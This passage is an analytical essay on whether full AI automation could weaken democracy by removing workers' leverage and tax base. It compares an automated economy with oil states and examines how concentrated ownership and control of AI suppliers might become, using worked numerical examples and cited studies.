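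Once established, democracies lasted partly because they outperformed dictatorships. Von Knebel cites an estimate that income per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes a democracy, as well as democracies' long record of success in war. He also thinks democracies have been better at gathering and using information, though AI might help dictatorships do the same. A dictatorship that could process data from a whole economy might avoid some of the Soviet Union's planning failures. But a country's overall performance is a weak safeguard against takeover from within, because a ruler who would own a large part of a slightly poorer country might still prefer dictatorship.

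Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy's rise. He points out that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is good evidence against the idea that private guns protect democracy, but it is weak evidence about strikes or mass protests. He also concentrates on transitions that rulers began or helped along, but rulers can do this because they fear revolt. Earl Grey, the British prime minister behind the 1832 reform, reportedly said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

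Revolt may also be possible only for short periods. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, models people who judge their living standards against what they are used to. They revolt only after a sharp fall, and they gradually get used to having less. If living standards fall by Δ, people adjust at rate γ per year, and revolt requires a felt loss larger than ε, then revolt is possible for about ln(Δ/ε)/γ years. Using estimates from research on happiness, Ova puts this at four to nine years. In this model, automation that reduced incomes slowly might never provoke a revolt, even if people ended up with very little.

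Ova also argues that elites redistribute only as much as they must to prevent a revolt. His own figures make this hard to believe as a full explanation. Before taxes and benefits, incomes in the United States and Finland were almost equally unequal in 2019, with Gini coefficients of 0.505 and 0.512. After taxes and benefits, the coefficients were 0.395 and 0.273. If fear of revolt explained the difference, Finland's elites would have to be much more afraid than America's. It seems more likely that elections, parties and unions affect how much a country redistributes even when nobody expects a revolt.

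### Decline without a decision to end democracy

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites choose to end democracy, but democracy could also weaken without anyone making that choice. *AI's Economic Peril* (Bell and Korinek, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy, and a weaker democracy adopts policies that increase inequality. Rich people gain influence over politics, corruption spreads, and public discontent helps populists. The government then becomes less able to tax the rich or support everyone else.

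How much inequality eventually rises depends on the strength of the feedback between inequality and weaker democracy. If automation raises the Gini coefficient by 4 points, and every extra point weakens democracy enough to add another half point later, the total rise is 4 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 8 points. If each point added three-quarters of a point, the total would be 16. If each added a full point or more, inequality would keep rising until something outside the loop stopped it. Nobody has measured the strength of this feedback for automation, and the evidence that inequality harms democracy is stronger for gradual erosion than for complete breakdown.

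The possibility of a runaway loop makes early action more valuable. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) recommend stronger unions, a tax system that does not favour machines over employees, and limits on the political influence of the wealthy. Unions would help only while employers still needed their members. If machines eventually left many people without work, Bell and Korinek would want other ways to distribute income, and they warn against making support conditional on work.

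Kulveit and colleagues give another reason to worry about relying on government payments. People who live on these payments can't threaten to withhold work or taxes, as wage earners can, and the state can threaten to stop paying them. Redistribution would solve poverty but make citizens more dependent on a government that depended less on them. Even a generous benefit would therefore not replace the leverage that came with a wage, unless the government could not take the benefit away.

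They also describe how elections could continue while voters lost control. Politicians might use AI systems first to advise on which laws to pass, and then to draft and interpret those laws. Citizens would find it harder to understand or object to the decisions, and the few human officials left would be less able to refuse an unjust order.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a corporate legal form for AI agents, responds to fears of gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They will keep the right to do so unless someone removes it, but in a fully automated economy a government that ignored an election result might face only court orders and demonstrations.

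*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people still did a fifth of essential tasks, citizens would keep some leverage, though less than they have today.

### Is ending a democracy like refusing to begin one?

Acemoglu and Robinson drew their evidence mainly from the extension of the vote in western Europe and the coups of twentieth-century Latin America. In rich democracies today, the danger seems to come mostly from elected leaders. Their model describes a contest between a rich minority and a poor majority, which does not fit a leader who wins elections and then weakens the courts, since such a leader may have support from both groups. The model gives some indication of whether rich people would help or resist, but it has no separate role for the leader.

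Ending a democracy is also harder than withholding one. In 1830, elites could keep the vote from working men by doing nothing, but today they would have to cancel elections or defy courts, and persuade thousands of officials and soldiers to go along. Many voters would feel they were losing something that belonged to them. Automation would reduce the number of people a plot needed, and automated armies would remove the need for soldiers, one of the largest groups. But a plot would still need many officials as long as people ran most government offices.

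Confidence in democracy can help protect it. Acemoglu and Robinson consider investments that pay off only if democracy lasts, such as a factory that sells abroad and would lose its customers after a coup. Owners make these investments only if they expect democracy to survive, and once they have invested, they have more to lose from a coup. So two countries with the same technology and inequality could end up with different governments because their owners had different expectations. This could also happen in an automated economy, as long as owners still need trade or the protection of independent courts.

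### Can votes and courts outlast the need for labour?

The history of conscription suggests that citizens can keep political rights after one of the original reasons for granting them is gone. Governments extended the vote partly because they needed mass armies. Britain's last conscripts left the forces in 1963 and the United States stopped drafting men in 1973, but neither country took the vote away from people it no longer needed as soldiers.

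This is encouraging, but the test is limited because both governments still needed their former conscripts as workers and taxpayers, and so had good reasons to keep them content. Full automation would remove the need for soldiers, workers and income-tax payers within a fairly short time.

Rights can also remain in law after they stop having practical effect. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) warns that AI could further concentrate wealth and power and leave only the façade of democracy.

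Citizens could use their votes to gain new sources of leverage while they still have the old ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that the state give every person a key to a portion of computing power, which only that person could use or lease to others. People could then withhold computing power much as workers withhold labour. This would work only if the state could not override the keys and many people withheld at once. If the keys covered 40% of a country's computing power and a quarter of their holders withheld their share, the country would lose 10% of its supply. That might be costly, but the government could probably withstand it for some time.

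Acemoglu and Robinson find that spreading assets more equally makes democracy safer in the long run, because voters then want lower taxes. But promising a large transfer of wealth can be dangerous, because owners who see it coming may mount a coup before it happens. Fear of land reform helped cause the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. After Chile's coup, the new rulers returned or exempted 43% of the land that the previous government had expropriated. This suggests it is safer to start spreading ownership early, while owners still need workers and would lose more from a coup.

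### Partial automation and the workers who remain

Until automation is nearly complete, it may raise wages even as the labour share, the fraction of output paid to workers, falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) starts from the fact that the average hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If workers produce £100 an hour and receive 60% of it, they earn £60. If automation raises output to £120 an hour and cuts their share to 55%, they earn £66.

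Autor and Kausik apply this to the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, and estimate that a lower labour share would raise average wages in all twelve. For the United States, cutting the labour share by 1% of its current level would raise the average wage by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. On the government measure they cite, the American share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, so it has been less stable in recent decades than the long-run average of about 60% suggests.

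The estimate for the United States uses 66 years of data, but the fitted equation explains less than a quarter of the variation in the outcome. The estimate also assumes competitive markets. If the labour share falls because a few firms have gained the power to hold down pay, wages fall too. Even if the average wage rises, particular groups of workers may lose heavily.

These results cannot extend to full automation. In Autor and Kausik's equations, the wage is zero when the labour share is zero. If an hour of work produced £1,000 of output but workers received only 1% of it, they would earn £10 an hour. Wages could therefore rise for years and then collapse, as in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues sketch. While wages were rising, voters might see little reason to protect themselves.

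High wages are also different from leverage. Suppose 1,000 dockers handle £10 million of cargo a day at a port, and the owner automates it so that 50 technicians handle £20 million. If nobody else can do their jobs, the technicians can stop twice as much trade as the dockers could, or £400,000 a day per worker instead of £10,000. They can probably win very good pay. The other 950 people have no leverage over the port.

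The leverage of the few technicians who remain after automation may do little for democracy. An owner can afford to buy off 50 people, and a government can vet them for loyalty more easily than it could vet 1,000. The technicians would also have to risk unusually good jobs on behalf of people outside their industry. American dockworkers and Hollywood writers have gone on strike to protect their own work from automation. Such strikes are easier to organise than one against a government that ignores a court. But a small group can coordinate more easily than a large one. If the people who run power stations, data centres and payment systems opposed a takeover, a few thousand of them might do more damage than a general strike does today.

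It is also unclear who these workers would be. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that manual workers may gain for a while at the expense of office workers, because AI will be ready before there are enough machines for it to operate. That would give leverage to electricians and lorry drivers. Von Knebel notes that skilled people are still a bottleneck in AI development, which gives engineers some leverage too. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely in which occupations they show as vulnerable, so any list of the last indispensable workers is a guess. Their leverage would also be temporary, since firms have most reason to automate the most expensive remaining jobs.

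### Treating elites as one actor

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the rich as a single player because they assume all rich people are identical. They also assume that a coup succeeds once enough rich people join, and that nobody holds back to let others take the risk. In the worked example, ending democracy saves the rich 26 a year, assuming they share the savings. In practice, a takeover would put one person or a small group in charge, and nothing would oblige the new ruler to leave other rich people's wealth alone. A rich person who expected to lose 40 to the ruler would rather pay 30 to the voters. Conflict among the rich could therefore protect democracy even after workers had lost all their leverage.

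Elections may exist even without a threat of revolt from below. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) presents a model in which ruling elites adopt elections to share power with one another, even though the poor never threaten to rebel and the government does not redistribute income. If democracy rests partly on such a bargain, automation would remove only some of its support. But elections that exist to settle disputes among elites may do little for everyone else, and elites need them only while no single group is strong enough to rule alone.

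## Would an automated economy make a government behave like an oil state?

It might, but oil states offer only limited evidence about rich democracies. Oil income seems to have helped dictators stay in power, at least since the 1970s, but there is little evidence that it ends established, wealthy democracies. But every oil state has still needed people for most other kinds of work, so none of them shows what full automation would do.

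### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies look after people mainly because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. A state that depends on taxes from many kinds of work can raise its revenue by making people more productive, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads, reliable courts and a safety net. If AI did the work, the state would depend on taxes from the companies that make and use AI, and spending on people would no longer pay for itself.

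The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more poverty and, on some accounts, less democracy. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be stronger. Oil states have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, but AI would not run out. Oil states also need people to staff their ministries and armies, whereas AI might eventually do that work. A country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income could fall behind countries that did not.

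The argument is incomplete for democracies, because citizens who pay no tax can still vote, and a party that closed the schools would probably lose the next election. A government that no longer needs people's work has a reason to want to escape elections, but it still needs a way to do so. Oil could help a ruler escape them in several ways, some of which would work differently in an automated democracy.

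One effect of oil wealth is that the ruler no longer needs to tax the public. Rulers who need taxes usually have to bargain with the people who pay them. In the 1850s, Peru earned so much from guano, which farmers abroad used as fertiliser, that it abolished its main tax on indigenous people and put off modernising its administration. An automated state would still need taxes, but mostly from the owners of machines. It would have to bargain with them instead of with wage earners, whereas a state that owns its oil may not have to bargain with anyone.

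A government with plenty of money can also use patronage, rewarding supporters with jobs, contracts and benefits and threatening to take them away. This would be most useful in executive aggrandisement, where the leader still has to win votes. Benefits give a leader a great deal to trade for loyalty if officials can decide who gets them, but little if the law entitles every adult to the same payment.

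Oil money also pays for police, soldiers and surveillance. Automation could make all three cheaper, so an automated state might not need unusual revenue to afford repression.

The effect on education would be slower. A government that earns nothing from educated workers may neglect schools, and people with little schooling may find it harder to organise or to challenge officials. But adults in rich democracies have already been to school, so this would take a generation to have much effect. Some people expect teaching to survive automation because parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that even if parents do, the state would have less reason to pay for them. But as long as parents can vote, the state has an electoral reason to pay for teachers, whatever the children will later earn.

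### How much revenue comes from work?

Tax revenue in the OECD's 38 member countries averaged 33.7% of GDP in 2023, the latest year with a full average breakdown, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). Social security contributions raised 8.8% of GDP, other payroll taxes 0.5% and personal income tax 8.2%. Part of that income tax came from pensions, investments and self-employment. In the 29 countries covered by a separate OECD chapter (2025), income tax raised 8.6% of GDP, and employees' pay supplied 6.0 percentage points of that, or about 70%. If that proportion holds for all the members, income tax on employees' pay raised about 5.7% of GDP.

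Together these taxes on employment raised about 15% of GDP, or 45% of all tax revenue. Other estimates of the share are slightly higher. The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) puts it at about half. The Brussels Times' *EU tax revenue hits €7.1 trillion as labour taxes drive growth* (2026) reports a European Commission figure of 51.5% for the European Union in 2024, with 26.8% from consumption and 21.6% from capital. In the United States, all personal income tax and social security contributions made up 63.5% of revenue in 2023. Dorrell's figure for American taxes on employment is higher, at just over 67%, so it probably uses a narrower definition of revenue.

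Now suppose the labour share fell from 60% of national income to 30%, or to nothing, while output, consumption and tax rates stayed the same. A rough calculation from the OECD averages gives these results, as percentages of GDP:

| Source of revenue | Labour share 60% | Labour share 30% | Labour share 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on employment | 15.0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Taxes on company profits and investment income | 4.3 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
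| All other taxes | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Total | 33.7 | 29.4 | 25.2 |

Revenue falls because governments tax work more heavily than capital. On these figures, they collect about 25% of what employers spend on labour but only about 11% of capital income. Every £100 that moves from wages to profits therefore costs the government about £14.

If the labour share halved, governments could replace the lost revenue by raising the average tax on capital income from 11% to 17%. With no labour income at all, they would need 19%. They could instead make up for a halved labour share by raising consumption tax revenue from 10.4% of GDP to 14.7%. These are large changes, but average tax revenue in the OECD rose by about nine percentage points of GDP between 1965 and 2023, twice what a halved labour share would require. If output doubled while the labour share halved, governments would collect about 75%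 more money than today without changing any tax rate.

Governments could also tax the remaining wages more heavily, up to a point. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP. If *L* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise, the limit is:

*L* ÷ (1 + *εL*)

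If *ε* is 1, the limit is 37.5% of GDP at a labour share of 60%, and 23% at a labour share of 30%. Once the labour share falls below about 18%, no tax rate on wages can raise the 15% of GDP that governments collect from them today.

The larger problem would be spending. Full automation would eliminate wages, which come to about 45% of GDP after these taxes. To replace even half of that income, a government would have to raise the tax on capital to about 42%. Voters would need the money to live on, and owners would have a strong reason to resist paying the tax.

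Drago and Laine say that the resource curse is taking hold when a rich country's revenue starts to look like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where natural resources supply about 30%, 75% and a third of state revenue respectively. A government that made up for a halved labour share by taxing capital would get about 35% of its revenue from capital income. It would meet this test, but so does Norway, one of the world's healthiest democracies. This suggests that who decides how to spend the money may matter more than where it comes from.

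### What the evidence on oil shows

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Countries that depended more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East. Ross found tentative support for most of the mechanisms above: low taxes combined with generous spending, larger security forces, and economies that moved few people into industrial and office jobs.

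However, comparisons between countries can make dependence on oil look like the cause of bad government when it is actually the result. If a government seizes private firms and ignores contracts, few industries besides oil will survive, and oil will make up most of the remaining economy.

To avoid this problem, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data from as far back as 1800 to test whether countries became more authoritarian over time as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and in many of their tests more resource income was associated with more democracy.

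Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that studying such a long period as a whole hid an important change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry as prices soared, and far more of the money went to the state. Andersen and Ross found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies after this change, but not before it. Their explanation fits the idea that rulers benefit only from income they control, but it relies on a few decades of data, in which the oil states had much else in common.

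If Andersen and Ross are right, a country's AI wealth would not protect a ruler as long as private companies kept the profits. A state that nationalised AI, or taxed it heavily enough to replace people's wages, would be closer to the oil states of the 1980s. Using AI profits to replace wages is the most obvious way to support people after automation, but it could also give a ruler the independent income that Drago and Laine fear. Leaving the profits with the companies would avoid that danger but make the public depend on the companies' owners.

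Most of this research is about why dictatorships last, not why democracies fall. Drago and Laine cite a more relevant 2019 study, in which Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Terry Lynn Karl's *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), a classic account of oil states, gives a possible reason. Karl argues that oil shapes a country's institutions most when it arrives before the country has built a capable state, something the rich democracies did long ago.

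Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Irwin and colleagues are clearly wrong that most citizens of Oman live in abject poverty, a claim they also make about Venezuela and Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers spend on the public when they fear for their own survival.

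That explanation is not very reassuring for an automated economy, where rulers might have less to fear from the public. Oman also shows that good public services do not require democracy, since Omanis could not vote out the sultan who provided them.

### When resource income protects democracy

Thad Dunning's *Crude Democracy* (2008) argues that resource income can either undermine or support democracy. It makes control of the state more valuable, which encourages coups. But it also lets a democratic government fund public services while taxing private wealth less, which gives the rich less reason to want a coup. Dunning expects the second effect to be stronger where private wealth is very unequal and resources do not dominate the economy, as in an unequal country with a sizeable and varied private sector.

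Venezuela is one of his main cases. Oil seems to have protected its democracy at first and later helped a president dismantle it. After 1958, oil money allowed elected governments to spend on the public without asking much of the rich, and democracy lasted while military governments took over much of South America. When oil revenue shrank in the 1980s and 1990s, the conflict over who should pay returned. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. He then weakened the courts and other checks, while high oil prices in the 2000s gave him plenty of money for popular programmes.

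An example with invented numbers shows how both effects can work. Private owners earn 100, and voters want public spending of 30. Resource income covers as much of this spending as it can, and taxes on the owners cover the rest. A coup would end those taxes, but the disorder would cost the owners 25. They would also get half of the resource income, and soldiers and officials would get the other half.

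| Resource income | Owners keep under democracy | Owners keep after a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 75 |
| 20 | 90 | 85 |
| 40 | 100 | 95 |
| 60 | 100 | 105 |

In this example, the owners prefer democracy when resource income is between 10 and 50. Below that range, they prefer a coup because their taxes under democracy are high. Above it, they prefer a coup because their taxes have already fallen to zero, while the gain from seizing the state keeps growing. If greater inequality led voters to want spending of 35, the range would narrow to between 20 and 50. In a more equal country where voters wanted only 20, owners would prefer democracy even with no resource income, so resource income could only put democracy at risk. This fits Dunning's view that resource income is more likely to protect democracy where wealth is unequal.

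Dunning's argument applies to AI only if the state can tax AI separately from the rest of the private economy. While AI companies are one industry among many, the state could tax them instead of farms, banks and hospitals, whose owners might then have less reason to oppose democracy. As automation spreads, profits in every industry would come from machines. Taxing AI would then mean taxing nearly all business owners, so the state would have no separate source of income to ease the conflict between voters and owners.

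### How much does Norway prove?

Norway was already a stable and fairly rich democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. It saves its oil income in a fund that Drago and Laine value at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. By convention, the government spends about 3% of the fund a year, roughly its expected return after inflation. A leader who wanted to spend the fund on supporters would first have to persuade parliament to abandon the convention.

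For rich democracies, Norway is a better comparison than Nigeria or the Congo. People who worry about AI often say that Norway is an exception and that the other two are more typical of what resources do to a country. The optimists reply that neither was a rich democracy when it began to export oil or minerals, so their experience is weak evidence about countries that are. Norway already had a well-run civil service, working courts, little corruption and an inquisitive press, according to Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist whom Drago and Laine quote. Most rich democracies have these too, though not always to the same degree.

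But Norway's survival alone proves very little. If resource wealth destroyed nine out of ten rich democracies that came into it, any one of them would still have a one in ten chance of surviving. Britain and the Netherlands also found large oil or gas fields as established democracies and survived. But even if the risk of failure were 60%, all three countries would survive about 6% of the time. And oil and gas never supplied as large a share of government revenue in Britain and the Netherlands as they have in Norway.

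Norway also never stopped taxing its people. According to the OECD, personal income tax and social security contributions made up 45.2% of Norwegian tax revenue in 2023, while corporate tax, much of it from oil, made up 28.8%. These taxes on people equaled 18.8% of GDP, above the OECD average of 17%. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can add a large resource income to ordinary taxes and survive, but it doesn't show what happens when the resource replaces people's work and the taxes on it.

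Ireland may be a closer match for the early stages of automation. It got 21.5% of its tax revenue from corporate tax in 2023, much of it from a few foreign technology and drug companies that could book their profits elsewhere. Its elections remain competitive. But it too still needs its workers, and personal income tax supplied nearly a third of its revenue.

### Would abundance make power less worth seizing?

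Some people expect full automation to make everyone so rich that few would risk much to seize power. This extends Przeworski and Limongi's explanation of why rich democracies have lasted. Elites could also afford to be generous. If output rose tenfold, a tenth of it would be enough to give everyone today's average income, and even a rather selfish elite might pay that much to avoid unrest.

How far this would deter a plotter depends on what they have to lose. Suppose each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them, success would multiply their wealth by ten, and failure would leave them with 1 unit. A plotter who starts with 10 units would need at least a 50% chance of success to justify trying, while one who starts with 10,000 would need at least 80%. Greater wealth discourages the attempt in this example, but it would not stop someone who thought a loyal automated army made success nearly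 certain.

Power also brings things that greater wealth cannot make more plentiful. A country has only one head of government, however rich it becomes. More wealth will not satisfy someone who wants to be obeyed, to impose a religion or to settle an old score. Rulers who have stolen billions often stay in office, partly because they fear prison or revenge if they leave.

Fear could also lead people who have no wish to rule to seize power. If automation let whichever faction took power keep it permanently, every faction would have a reason to act before its rivals did. More wealth would not remove that reason and could strengthen it, because each faction would have more to lose if a rival won.

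Elites also might not remain generous once they no longer needed anyone else. People often find moral justifications for what benefits them. Europeans had largely stopped enslaving fellow Christians by the time they began to colonise the Americas, but when plantations made slavery profitable, many justified enslaving Africans as a way to civilise and convert them. A similar change in attitudes towards supporting people who did no work might take decades, and elections would be those people's main way to resist it.

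Even if the argument is right, it is mostly about living standards. A ruler who gave everyone a comfortable income could still carry out an authoritarian takeover by cancelling elections. Abundance protects democracy only if it makes people less willing to seize power.

### How AI income differs from oil

In most oil states, the government owns the oil, but private companies own most AI, so a government gets only the share of the profits it can tax. This makes it harder for a ruler to rely on AI income without anyone's agreement, though the owners could use that income to influence the government.

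Oil states sell much of their oil abroad, so their revenue depends little on customers at home. AI companies sell to firms and households throughout the economy. A ruler who wrecked that economy would lose revenue, and customers could move to another supplier or stop buying. This check on the ruler weakens if people lose their wages and most customers are automated firms. Drago and Laine imagine an economy in which such firms trade mainly with one another and hardly need human consumers.

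Competition between AI companies would reduce the profits a government could capture. An easily drilled oilfield earns far more than it costs to run because such fields are scarce. Suppose an AI system costs £1 to run and does a job worth £10 to the customer. If only one company offers it, that company can charge close to £10 and keep nearly all the gain. If ten equally good companies compete, the price falls towards £1 and customers keep the gain. The state then can't fund itself from large AI profits and must tax the many businesses that use AI. An oil-like economy is therefore more likely if AI depends on something that only a few suppliers can provide.

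An oilfield also can't be moved abroad, whereas Irwin and colleagues point out that an AI company can put its software and patents in the name of a subsidiary in a low-tax country and report its profits there. This would limit how much a ruler could extract from the company, but also how much a democracy could tax it to support the public. Data centres, power lines and customers are harder to move. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose research on a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models that a government would collect where the customers are. Cloud companies would check how much people used the models and report the tax due. That would help reduce tax avoidance, but a government that got much of its money through a few cloud companies would be rather like one that lives on oil royalties.

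Since AI companies can sell across borders, many rich democracies might receive little AI income. Irwin and colleagues note that most of the leading companies are in a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China. Elsewhere, automation could reduce revenue from taxes on wages while much of the profit went abroad. These countries would be more like oil importers than oil states. Their governments would be short of money for patronage, but also for supporting people who had lost their jobs. They would also depend on foreign suppliers for AI that their whole economy needed.

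AI is more dangerous than oil in the way that matters most for citizens. Both can give the state a new source of income, but full automation would also remove the old one, the taxes workers pay. When Norway's oil began to flow, its teachers, engineers and shop workers were still as useful as before, and the government still needed their taxes.

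## Who would own and control an automated economy?

If ownership stays as unequal as it is now, a small part of the population would receive most of the income from an automated economy. It is less clear whether a few companies would also control the AI used by every industry. Ownership and control matter because a diverse economy can protect democracy only if it has many owners who can act independently of the government and of one another.

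### Four kinds of diversity

An economy can be diverse in its industries, its firms, its owners, or the people who control the inputs that everything else needs. A country with farms, banks, hospitals and carmakers has many industries, but one company might dominate each of them. Thousands of firms might belong to a few investment groups, much as many Turkish media outlets belonged to holding companies. Firms with separate owners might all depend on the same input, such as a power grid or a leading AI model.

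Suppose ten industries each produce 10% of a country's output, and each pays 30% of its revenue to AI suppliers. Together the suppliers receive 30% of output, so a supplier with half the market receives 15%. That is more than any industry produces and about twice the 7% each industry keeps after paying for AI.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the market shares:

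*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The index is 1 if a single firm has the whole market, and 1/*n* if *n* firms have equal shares. For the ten industries it is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. If the AI suppliers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, their index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index.

Suppose also that each industry has 100 firms of equal size. One investment group controls 40 firms in every industry, and each of the remaining firms has a different owner. All three AI suppliers buy their chips from the same manufacturer.

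| Layer | Shares | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industries | 10 with 10% each | 0.10 | 10 |
| Firms | 1,000 with 0.1% each | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Owners | 1 with 40%, 600 with 0.1% each | 0.16 | 6.2 |
| AI suppliers | 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Chip manufacturers | 1 with 100% | 1.00 | 1 |

Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 0.18. The AI market in this economy would have an index more than twice that high, even though a researcher who counted industries or firms would consider the economy very diverse.

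The index measures how the market is divided, not how much damage a supplier could do by stopping work. If one of the ten industries shut down, the country would lose 10% of its output, assuming the other nine could manage without it. If the largest AI supplier stopped work and nobody could replace it, output might fall by 50%. If the other two suppliers could each expand by a fifth, the loss would be 40%. If customers could switch to a free model that did the work 80% as well, the loss would be 10%. The supplier's leverage depends on how easily customers can replace it, and its income is a poor guide to that.

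### How concentrated is AI today?

The revenue of the leading AI companies is still tiny compared with the economy. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites expected 2025 revenue of $13 billion for OpenAI, about 0.01% of world output, which it puts at about $110 trillion. Revenue has since grown quickly. Unnamed sources put Anthropic's annual run rate above $65 billion (Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026) and OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion (Axios, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). If they are right, the two companies' combined annualized revenue is about 0.12% of world output.

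The AI suppliers in the example received 30% of output, about 240 times the two companies' share of world output. If that share tripled every year, it would reach 30% in about five years, but companies rarely keep growing so fast once they are large.

Only a few companies compete to have the best model. Goldstein and Salib name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about six months behind the leading companies' models.

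Open models still score below the leading closed model. Xiaomi claims that its best open model scores 46.3 on an index of general ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026). Artificial Analysis (September 2026) gives the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58.

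How much a six-month lag matters depends on the use. A business can process invoices with a slightly older model, but in a contest between hackers or armies, six months could be a large advantage. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI can do reliably doubles every seven months. At that rate, the leaders could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the followers. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts the doubling time at about four months, which would raise the ratio to 2.8.

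The production of advanced chips is more concentrated than that of AI models. Goldstein and Salib accept this, although they argue against the idea of an AI monopoly. They point to ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for others. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, still has high profit margins, but AMD, Intel and Google are trying to win its customers. Even with more competition in design, manufacturing would remain a chokepoint, because AMD and Google, like Nvidia, rely on TSMC to make their AI chips.

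Open models don't remove this dependence. A firm can copy one for free, but it still needs chips to run it, and many firms rent those from a cloud company. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that a cloud company with its own AI models could favour them over its rivals' models. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes parts of the AI supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies, meaning they have only one or a few sellers.

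Barnett (2026) sees little reason so far for competition authorities to intervene. The large technology platforms compete with one another at every stage of the supply chain, and with specialist companies at particular stages. This is reassuring about prices and quality, which competition law mostly protects. But a supplier that offers excellent AI at a fair price might still be able to bring a hospital or a ministry to a halt.

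### Why control might become more concentrated

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of supplying a quantity *Q*, then in a natural monopoly:

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

AI seems to fit this description because training a model is expensive but each use of it is cheap. If two companies each serve half the customers, both have to pay to train a model. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly.

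*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how governments could make the concentration worse. Politicians who want growth and fear falling behind China would exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They would then help to finance the favoured companies, protect them from competition and guard their models against theft. With cheap capital and lighter regulation, these companies could buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and businesses that use AI. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole" because it absorbs much of the rest of the economy. He cites Stargate as an early sign of governments favouring particular companies. Several companies announced this $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure at the White House in January 2025.

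Owners who became rich in this way would be in a weak position to resist a takeover, because their profits would depend on exemptions and contracts that the government could withdraw.

AI suppliers might also be able to take the profits of firms that had come to depend on them, which economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and spends 60 on wages and 30 on everything else, leaving a profit of 10. It replaces its staff with AI that costs 20, so its profit rises to 50. Once the staff have gone, the supplier raises its price to 60, which takes the whole gain of 40 and returns the firm's profit to 10. The firm would gain nothing by going back to human staff, because they would cost just as much and it would have to find and train them.

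A rival selling equally good AI for 20 would prevent this. A worse alternative would also limit the price. If an open model cost 20 to run and its mistakes cost the firm another 10, the supplier could charge no more than 30.

The same dependence would let suppliers coerce people. Carvalho suggests they could deny access to firms or individuals they disliked, or secretly give them worse AI, which would be hard to prove. They could even withdraw AI from a whole country, which he compares to a national strike. Unlike a strike, which needs large numbers of workers to agree, a withdrawal would need only a quick decision by the supplier's managers.

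Carvalho presents this as a possible disaster, not the most likely outcome. It requires lasting barriers that keep competitors out of the market. He thought such barriers had become much less likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable open model, in January 2025.
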